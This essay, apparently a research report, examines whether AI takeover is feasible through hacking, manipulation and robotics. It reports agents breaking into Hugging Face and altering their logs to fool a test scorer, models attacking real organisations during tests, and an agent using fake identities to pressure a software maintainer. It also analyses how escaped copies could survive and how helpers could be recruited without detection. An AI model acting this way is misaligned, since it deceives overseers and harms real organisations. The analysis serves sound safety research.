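In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that may include impossible tasks. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request and found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers without solving the tasks properly (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. About 1,200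 agents had found one another on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

The effort was pointless because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer OpenAI used did not make the check the agents were worried about.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they still ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring.

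The agents first messaged one another on 12 May and reached the internet without permission on 26 May. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later handled a security incident did not know what it meant. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service and it stopped working. Staff repaired it and restarted the tests. The repair happened to erase the agents' message board, but by 8 July the agents had rebuilt it and were online again.

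The main attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed within days, with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in its systems led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests, and the next day it linked them to the attack.

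The agents operated inside OpenAI for about ten weeks, mostly because nobody understood the warning signs. They were not hiding well, since they knocked out a company service. Some agents altered records of their own actions, but they did so to deceive the scorer, not the security staff. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would presumably take more care.

The agents also had help that an escaped AI might lack, since OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards for the tests and let some agents use enormous amounts of computing power.

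OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", although the agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over. OpenAI found that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is some evidence for the premise about motive, because the agents gathered power as a means to an ordinary goal.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls. It then gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation containing security systems that they might try to attack. Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, although OpenAI warns that passing tests does not prove a model is reliable. An AI that wants to stay hidden has to deceive its developer as well as its victims. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, Astra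 could sometimes carry out sabotage without the company's monitors noticing.

### Three more organisations

The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations. Each model was trying to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment.

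| Model | What it reached | What ended the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Credentials and several hundred rows of a company's data | Not the model, which recognised that the target was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 real computers that ran its malicious software, and more of one security company's systems | A public software library removed the program automatically after about an hour |
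| An internal research model | One company's online application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The earliest of these attacks took place in April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the attacks. The models used only basic techniques, so these cases are as much evidence about ordinary companies' security as about AI.

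Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The company benefits from that interpretation, but the models' recorded reasoning partly supports it. Mythos 5 did a good deal of harm without intending any. It recognised that releasing its program on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year as 2026.

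### Attacks since October

People who intend harm have started to use AI agents too. A Reuters investigation from October 2026, summarised by HuffPost Greece, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at over 100 companies. A researcher estimated that the computing cost $5,000, or about $50 for each company breached. The damage seems to have been limited. The machinery maker Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said that only a minor page of product instructions was affected. The researcher could watch the operation because the hacker had left his own control system open to the internet.

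In November Google described what it called the first attack in which an AI system found and exploited flaws with no human involvement. Kumari says in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto (2026) notes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools gain speed but lose stealth, leaving plenty of traces.

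Other attacks have hit more important targets. Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that India's computer emergency agency warned that attackers had used AI to trigger unauthorised payments.

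The website *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which the attackers used AI or probably did. Of these, 177 date from the first ten and a half months of 2026. The AI only assisted a person in most cases, but ran the attack alone in 25. The site counts published reports, so part of the increase may come from journalists and security companies paying more attention.

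### Can defenders keep up?

Some evidence from 2026 supports Buterin's view that defenders will eventually have the advantage. After Astra broke the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had it write fixes for the flaws and told the makers about them. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, and found and fixed several, including one that would have let attackers impersonate other users. Hugging Face used AI to work through more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions in hours instead of days.

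Hugging Face's staff first tried leading commercial models, but the safety filters unexpectedly blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

Attackers can download open-weight models too. AISI estimates that the best of these are four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for those released in the first nine months of 2025. If companies keep attackers from using their strongest models, defenders get a head start roughly equal to the current gap.

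Finding a flaw before attackers do protects nobody until people install the fix. Releasing a fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was wrong with it. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers with AI can now do this within hours. Defenders have often taken much longer to install fixes. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals two months after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used.

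Suppose attackers need ten days to turn a fix into an attack, and a company takes 30 days to install the fix. The company is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days, however good the company's own bug-finder is. If the company installs fixes within a day, the exposure disappears. Many organisations cannot move that fast, because they have to check that an update will not break anything, and a hospital or power station cannot restart its equipment whenever it likes.

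Attacks on flaws that have no fix yet are also becoming more common. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Google phát hiện cuộc tấn công hoàn toàn tự động bằng AI*, a Vietnamese newspaper article citing Tom's Hardware, reports 22 such attacks in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. For now, attackers seem to be gaining more from AI than defenders. Buterin may still be right about the long run, but a takeover attempt could come before then.

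Another defence is to keep important systems offline, so that an AI cannot reach them through the internet, however many flaws it knows about. Such systems can still be sabotaged, as Stuxnet showed at an Iranian plant that was offline. Somebody probably carried the worm inside. An AI would need a person to do the same, so it would lose one of the main advantages of hacking, which is not needing human help.

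### From a network to physical power

Hackers have been causing physical damage for years. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. More recently, Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Politico report, mentions a series of attacks on supermarket refrigeration, which people partly blame on Iran. AISI's Cooling Tower results suggest that AI agents are learning to do this too, at least when nobody is defending the system.

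All of this is sabotage, which would not by itself give an AI control. A long power cut across a continent could kill a great many people, but it could also cut off the AI's own electricity. To turn hacking into lasting control, an AI would have to command machines that keep working when their owners want them to stop. Most factories, power stations and armies still depend on people who can refuse orders or unplug machines, although that would change if robots took over their work.

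Hacking is a more promising way to get money. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, enough to pay for a lot of computing. The AI agents of 2026 were less successful. During its attack, Mythos 5 tried several ways to raise money for a phone number, which it needed to register an account, and all of them failed.

With stolen money or stolen access, an AI could run copies of itself on computers its developers did not control, as in Karnofsky's scenario. Having many copies would help it survive somewhere, but not hold a particular network. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of being discovered each day. It then has a 74% chance of lasting a month in a network, but less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. If the AI has copies in 100 networks and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one survives the year is about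 92%. If it needs to stay in one specific network for the year, such as an army's, its chance is still less than 3%. In practice the risks would not be independent, because people who found one copy would start looking for the others.

Breaking into poorly defended networks now meets most of the conditions for being easy. It takes an AI hours or days and requires no human helpers, and an attempt costs only a few dollars, so failures hardly matter. It is unclear whether an AI could keep doing this without someone stopping it. People ended the Hugging Face attack within days of starting to look, and no public case shows an AI holding a network for long against defenders who knew it was there. Hacking alone could plausibly give an AI money, secrets and somewhere to hide, and could do enormous damage, but it would not put the AI in charge while people could still disconnect the machines and run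 the essential ones by hand.

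## Is social manipulation easy?

Where hacking fails, an AI might still get a person to carry a worm into a building, approve some code or leave the power on. Takeover stories call all of this manipulation or persuasion, but the words cover at least four abilities:

| Ability | Use in takeover stories |
|---|---|
| Changing opinions | The public or officials stop wanting to restrict the AI |
| Getting a single act | A stranger mixes Yudkowsky's proteins in a beaker |
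| Recruiting people for long or secret work | Accomplices rent property and servers for Karnofsky's AIs |
| Steering institutions | Company leaders and officials give Agent-5 more and more authority in *AI 2027* |

Researchers have mostly measured how well AI changes people's opinions, but few takeover scenarios depend on that alone. The beaker scenario requires one stranger to cooperate for an afternoon, while the hidden headquarters and the transfer of authority require people to keep cooperating for months or years, some of them against their own interests. TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, presented as one of many possible paths, also combines social engineering with long-horizon planning.

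### Champion debaters against AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

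The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of these, 43 returned after eight hours of coaching. During the coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

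| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

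In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p. The stakes were tiny, though, and most of the difference came from donors giving more rather than more people giving.

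The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When the donors got a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, their earlier conversations with the AI or the canvassers had no detectable effect on how much they gave. An AI that needs people's continued support would have to keep talking to them, and the experiments do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

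Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This looks more like arguing with a very well-read person who types instantly than like hypnosis. The advantage might be much smaller in a meeting, where people wouldn't listen to someone making 37 factual claims in a few minutes.

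### More claims, less accuracy

An earlier and larger study had already linked persuasion to the volume of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 AI models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This counts against scenarios in which an AI finds each person's secret weakness, although these models knew only a few facts about each participant. An AI that had read somebody's email for ten years would know far more.

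Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the usual share. The false claims seem to be a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

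People in the debater experiments were very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. A rival persuader with time to check the claims could still expose the errors.

### From agreement to action

Changing somebody's mind and getting them to act are different skills. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and of the eight tested, arguing from facts about the issue produced the fewest. Opinions changed mostly among people who had disagreed,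 while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised.

An AI that wants helpers might therefore do better to look for sympathisers than to convert opponents. With hundreds of millions of people to choose from, it could probably find a few who would agree to almost anything.

Searching for human helpers is risky for an AI that needs to stay secret. Suppose that one person in 100 will help with something plainly illicit, and that each person who refuses has a 1% chance of reporting the request. The AI would face about 99 refusals on average for each helper it finds, and the chance that none of those 99 people reports it is 0.99^99, or about 37%. If it needs ten helpers, it would face about 990 refusals, and the chance falls to about 0.005%. It could improve those odds by building trust first and revealing what it wants gradually, as spy recruiters do.

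*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing a relationship of that kind. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, one a person and one an AI, believing that both were people. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten volunteers), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The gap is uncertain because the two partners recommended different apps and the human partners had only six hours of training, and installing an app is a small favour.

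The same researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-scam operations, most of them victims of trafficking. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards described using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate and draft messages. Insiders said that trafficked workers cost less than AI, and as of 2025 the operations still left the hardest part of the manipulation, getting the money, to senior human specialists.

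### Delusion and dependence

Ordinary chatbots have affected a few people far more strongly than any of these experiments did, apparently without anyone intending it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases, collected by a support organisation, the Human Line Project, in which long conversations left people convinced of outlandish beliefs. Reports link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. The paper also simulates a perfectly rational user and finds that a flattering chatbot can mislead even that user by presenting only true facts that confirm what the user already suspects.

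*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 391,562 messages from 19 affected users' chatbot conversations. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. These users or their families came forward because something had gone badly wrong, so the figures cannot show how common such cases are.

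OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week show severe mental* (2025) reports 800 million weekly users, so these groups are about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively. Many of them may have been ill or lonely before they used ChatGPT.

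By February 2026, OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users and was preparing to let adults name a trusted contact, according to its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Early safeguards have not eliminated the problem. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from the real conversations of 18 affected users, found that current chatbots still behave in ways associated with delusional spirals.

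These cases are good evidence that text on a screen can take over a person's life, but much weaker evidence that an AI could direct that life towards a goal. The chatbots mostly amplified ideas the users already had. One user tried to found a church, which was of no obvious use to the chatbot. Deluded people are also unreliable accomplices, and they attract attention.

Users' attachment might be more useful to an AI. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, then restored it for paying users within days after many of them complained. The company changed its plans because people were fond of the model, although the model had not organised the complaints.

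### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to manipulate a specific person into taking a specific action. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test that the institute ran 122 times with seven models, with internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

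In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour.

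Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive people or forbidden it to. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but it also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI does not know when the agent understood that the people were real. The institute also thinks several attempts nearly succeeded, because only human vigilance stopped them.

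People have done better with the same tactic by being patient. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on many Linux computers. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that the maintainer was too slow. The agent in AISI's test also thought of using false identities, but it was trying to win approval within days. An agent that could keep up the deception for two years, on a hundred projects at once, would be a much more serious threat.

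### Helpers who need no persuading

An AI with money may not have to persuade anyone. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that can hire people online gains their physical abilities, such as driving cars and moving objects.

RentAHuman, a marketplace built for AI agents to hire people, opened in February 2026. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs listed there on one day that month. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the typical job had attracted 29 applications. Software had posted 99 of the jobs, but a person could have been behind any of them, and workers had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI was employing them. Some jobs were plainly suspicious, such as creating accounts for someone else or impersonating them. Seven simple screening rules would have caught 52 listings with one false alarm,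 but the marketplace had no such screening. Its records of completed work are inconsistent, so the applications show that people were willing to do the jobs but not whether they did them.

Hiring people therefore makes single acts easy to obtain in the sense that matters for takeover. An AI can get them done quickly, a refusal does little harm to its plan, and the helper knows nothing worth reporting. Hiring the person with the beaker might cost less than buying the proteins. The AI still needs the money, which Mythos 5 failed to raise during its attack, and it has to divide the plan into tasks that look innocent. Someone who will collect a parcel for $25 also has no reason to guard a server room when the police arrive.

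### Persuasion as the earliest route

Some writers think persuasion could make all the other tools unnecessary. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines a point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks the easiest way for an AI to reach it is to become superhumanly persuasive, so that it can convince people not to stop it. This might happen before AI has spread through the economy and before it is superintelligent in other ways. (He puts the chance that the first AIs to pass that point would want to eliminate humanity at 20%.)

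The argument is attractive because persuasion removes several obstacles at once. If people do not want to stop an AI, it can work openly, and they will keep running its power stations and building its data centres. Persuasion also requires no laboratory, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to AI systems every week.

But in a real dispute other people would argue back, whereas participants in the debater experiments heard only one side in each conversation. The results therefore don't show what happens when two equally capable AIs disagree in front of the same listener. Persuasive AI is also fairly easy to build. In the 2025 study, extra training made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The contest could still be unequal, since developers can decide which positions their models will argue for. Buterin's personal advisers would help only if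 someone had managed to make them loyal.

Attention also limits persuasion. The participants were paid to sit through a conversation that most people would abandon, and an AI cannot persuade someone it never reaches. Distrust may be a weaker limit than expected, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. But no experiment has tested how people respond when warned that an AI has been lying to gain power, which is very different from being told that an AI wrote a message.

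These limits matter least for the people who matter most. Executives and researchers at an AI company may consult its models all day, so the AI already has their attention. It would not have to convert them to anything strange. It could encourage them to believe that the system is safe enough and that a pause would only help a competitor, which many of them would like to believe anyway. (In gradual disempowerment, people hand over control without any AI having to deceive them.)

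Institutions have one protection that individuals lack, because a single dissenter can warn others, though this helps only if somebody listens. Suppose that ten officials oppose giving an AI more power, and that each has a 48% chance of changing their mind, the same rate as opponents in the debater experiments. If they decide independently, a majority changes sides about a third of the time, but all ten do so only 0.06% of the time. An AI is therefore far more likely to succeed if it only needs to win a vote than if it needs everybody to keep quiet. Officials also influence one another, so persuading a respected leader could bring several others along.

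### A test of costly cooperation

A better experiment would measure whether people keep helping when they have to give something up, because takeover scenarios depend on such help. Volunteers would agree in advance to a study that involves deception, then join a harmless project for six months. One group would work for an AI recruiter and another for a skilled human recruiter. A third would get the same pay and instructions but no persuasion, so that researchers could separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of money.

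The requests would escalate from a few unpaid hours, to some of the volunteers' own money (which the researchers would later return), to keeping a harmless secret from a colleague. In the fourth month, an independent person would show the volunteers evidence that the recruiter had been lying. Half of each group would also have a rival AI that argued for leaving. The researchers would measure the share still working and keeping the secret at the end as the main outcome, and also count how many people reported the recruiter. With a standard two-sided test, about 260 people in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference between shares of 10% and 20%.

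If the AI kept far more people than the human recruiter did, even after the warning and with a rival arguing against it, sceptics would lose their best reasons for doubting that an AI could recruit accomplices. If the volunteers who received only pay and instructions stayed just as long, the main concern would be money. If most people left or reported the recruiter once they saw the evidence, manipulation would seem to work only until somebody noticed it. A second version could test institutions. Teams would run a simulated company and decide how much authority to give an AI, after one member of each team had privately seen evidence that it was deceiving them.

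## Is robotics easy, and can AI do without people?

People operate the power stations that AI runs on, manufacture its chips and replace the parts that break. An AI might defeat people without robots, by killing them with a virus or breaking into their networks. But if it killed its human workforce, it would soon lose its electricity unless robots could take over the work.

Cotra, the researcher whose computing estimates Karnofsky used, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after all humans had died. She argues that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before killing the last person, or they would destroy themselves too. An AI that did not care about its own survival could ignore this requirement.

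### Turchin's five requirements

Alexey Turchin, who had earlier catalogued AI catastrophes with Denkenberger, considered in 2023 what an AI would have to build before attacking everyone. His essay, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, lists five requirements:

- Concealment: people who see the infrastructure going up will attack it before the AI can finish.
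- Sudden killing: survivors of a slow attack have time to retaliate.
- Independence: an AI that needs human workers loses its power supply along with them.
- Fast construction: the first AI has to finish before rival AIs catch up.
- Better computing: the AI has to become much more intelligent than its rivals, and stop depending on a few data centres that people could bomb or switch off.

Nanotechnology would meet all five if it worked as it does in Yudkowsky's story. Turchin could think of only two others that might come close. One is a world where every household already owns a robot, and the other is living organisms that an AI could program to do its work, though it could not run its own computations on them.

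Most takeovers would not need all five items on the list. An AI that people trust can build factories openly, and one that already commands the strongest army does not have to kill everyone at once. Independence is the hardest of the five to drop, because any AI that intends to outlive humanity needs it.

### One captured country

Many people doubt both nanotechnology and superintelligence, so Turchin also described a slower route that uses neither. The AI first gains control of one country, perhaps as the secret adviser of a politician who wins an election, or through a staged coup. It then builds a robot economy there, with humanoid robots operating machines designed for people. Finally it attacks the rest of the world with several pathogens, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

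Turchin thought the middle step might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. He also thought the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the whole world's. If the captured country started with 2% of the world's output, it would have to double its output between five and six times, or about once every nine weeks to finish in a year. Even researchers who expect a robot boom usually estimate that each doubling would take several times longer.

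The plan also has to stay secret while that happens. Turchin suggests building underground, which rules out solar power, and admits that hiding so much would be difficult. He adds that other AIs might use the delay to capture countries of their own.

The AI might be able to have robots built openly, though, and hide only who was really in charge. Governments already pay companies to build robots, and a country that automated its factories would probably boast about it.

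### Starting again from scrap

In an online debate about whether AI doom depends on nanotechnology, one AI safety researcher argued that an AI could manage with almost no infrastructure. He imagined that everybody on Earth had died, leaving one AI, as clever as John von Neumann, on a chip connected to a solar panel. The AI controls two simple robots, which collect chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. The robots also build more robots out of scrap and repair one another.

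He pointed out that solar panels can last 30 years and that graphics chips reportedly last for decades. Students have spent about $20,000 to build fingerless robots that can vacuum and cook a meal when a person controls them remotely, so crude bodies can do a lot if something intelligent controls them.

His opponent replied that power grids would collapse within days without people to maintain them, and that the AI would run out of electricity long before it could rebuild an industry. He conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild everything, though "painfully and slowly". He had earlier guessed that rebuilding would take at least 300 years for AIs that took over without first automating the economy. But he thought the delay still mattered, because it would leave copies that escape from a company's data centres able to do little by themselves. That would make guarding the data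 centres more useful.

Electricity is a relatively small problem. A powerful AI chip uses about 1,000 watts, and a 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 80 watts over 24 hours, so about a dozen panels and some batteries could run one chip. The assumption that such a clever AI fits on a single chip is harder to accept, since today's leading models run on many chips at once.

The example also begins with everyone already dead, so it shows that an AI might recover after human extinction, but not that it could cause the extinction. The survivors of a pandemic could easily smash two robots and a solar panel. An AI with millions of robots in many countries would be much harder to destroy, but it would be starting with far more than the example assumes.

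### What it takes to make a chip

Scavenged chips eventually fail. If 5% of them failed each year, about a fifth would still work after 30 years. The AI would therefore have a few decades to learn how to make new ones.

Cotra writes that making and running chips without people would require machines to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and put up buildings and power supplies for the finished chips. Silicon for chips can contain only about one foreign atom in a billion. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and it relies on thousands of suppliers. A chip may go through about a thousand steps. If each step works 99.9% of the time, about 37% of the chips come through all of them intact. If each works 99% of the time, only about four in 100,000 do.

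An AI that could wait could use simpler machines. The researcher with the two robots suggested drawing circuits with beams of electrons, which is too slow for today's companies but could work if the AI filled enormous warehouses with the equipment. The AI would then not need ASML's machines, but it would still need pure materials and a way to repair the equipment.

Repair may be the hardest part to automate. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, discuss what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained. Lee thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know how to keep a particular machine working. Cotra replied that companies will train AIs to do these jobs because it is profitable, and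 that future AIs may be good enough at reading, experimenting and learning from mistakes to work out the rest.

Her first answer requires people to automate the factories before the AI attacks. Her second repeats the hope from the discussion of nanotechnology that a cleverer mind needs fewer experiments.

Turchin's one year looks much too short for this. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, even with experienced staff and willing suppliers. An AI in control of a country could stockpile chips first, which would postpone the problem for years, but it would still need power and repairs from the first day.

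Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to measure how this number changes, because once it falls to thousands, an AI could perhaps bribe or coerce enough people to keep itself running. Lee gives mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces as examples of places where a robot might do 99% of the work but a person has to be there for the rest. He thinks AIs might be able to run a society by giving people orders through earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people, although he hopes nobody would accept it.

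Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of about 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

### Robots in late 2026

Humanoid robots get most of the attention because they could work in places designed for people. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 of them in 2025. Counts for 2026 vary widely, partly because companies define humanoids differently, as HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* notes. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a little over 22,000 for the first half of the year, while an industry official quoted in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) claims more than 40,000 for China alone. By comparison,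 more than two million ordinary industrial robots already work in China.

Most humanoid robots do little useful work. Denain and Rivière think buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. Tesla says it has begun producing its Optimus robot in California, but according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*, this year's robots will stay inside the company for testing and data collection. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has called reliability a central obstacle.

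At a BMW factory in South Carolina, a humanoid robot from the American company Figure worked for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months and loaded 90,000 metal parts, about one every 50 seconds. It did only that job. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that humanoids slow down or stop when a part or its position changes.

At a Chinese car-parts factory described in City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, humanoid robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, and now succeed more than 98% of the time. At this speed, a 2% failure rate means a failure about every half hour, which somebody has to deal with. A job with 35 such steps in a row would go right only about half the time. By the article's estimate, humanoids will need at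 least another eight years before they can do harder jobs in car factories, such as welding and fitting wiring.

Soft materials are a useful test of dexterity because a robot has to grip them firmly without pulling them out of shape. Aitu, a Chinese company, claims that its robots separate pieces of one type of fabric, for one kind of garment, successfully 97% of the time. Aitu's general manager says in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) that the robots are "still unable to run an entire production flow without human involvement".

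Robot prices are falling quickly. PrimeBOT sells personal robots from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, but these are built for companionship at home rather than factory work. Centrum.cz cites a study that says a complete humanoid system costs 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns, or very roughly $100,000 to $230,000. It also reports that nobody has published evidence of a humanoid paying for itself on a production line.

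Whether this changes quickly depends on why robots are so limited. Cotra suspects that their "brains" limit them more than their bodies do. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, agrees, noting that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook. If control is the problem, better software could improve every existing robot at once. Lee worries more about hands and durability. Software can reduce a problem like motors wearing out after a week, but it probably can't solve it.

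The trials suggest that both sides are partly right. Robots that stop when a part changes need better control, and Musk's complaint about reliability is probably about the hardware too.

The most pessimistic timetable depends on an invented number. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as picking up a cup. In a numerical example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), machines automate a physical task about 80 years after a mental one. This gap results from two assumptions, that the physical task needs ten million times as much computing and that the supply of computing grows by about 22% a year. If the supply doubled every year instead, the gap would be 23 years.

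### How fast robots could build robots

People still run the factories that make robots. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, work out when a robot population could grow without them. Let r be the number of new robots that each working robot produces in a year, and let δ be the rate at which robots wear out. The population can grow by itself only if P, defined as follows, is greater than 1:

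P = (r ÷ δ) × e^(K × a)

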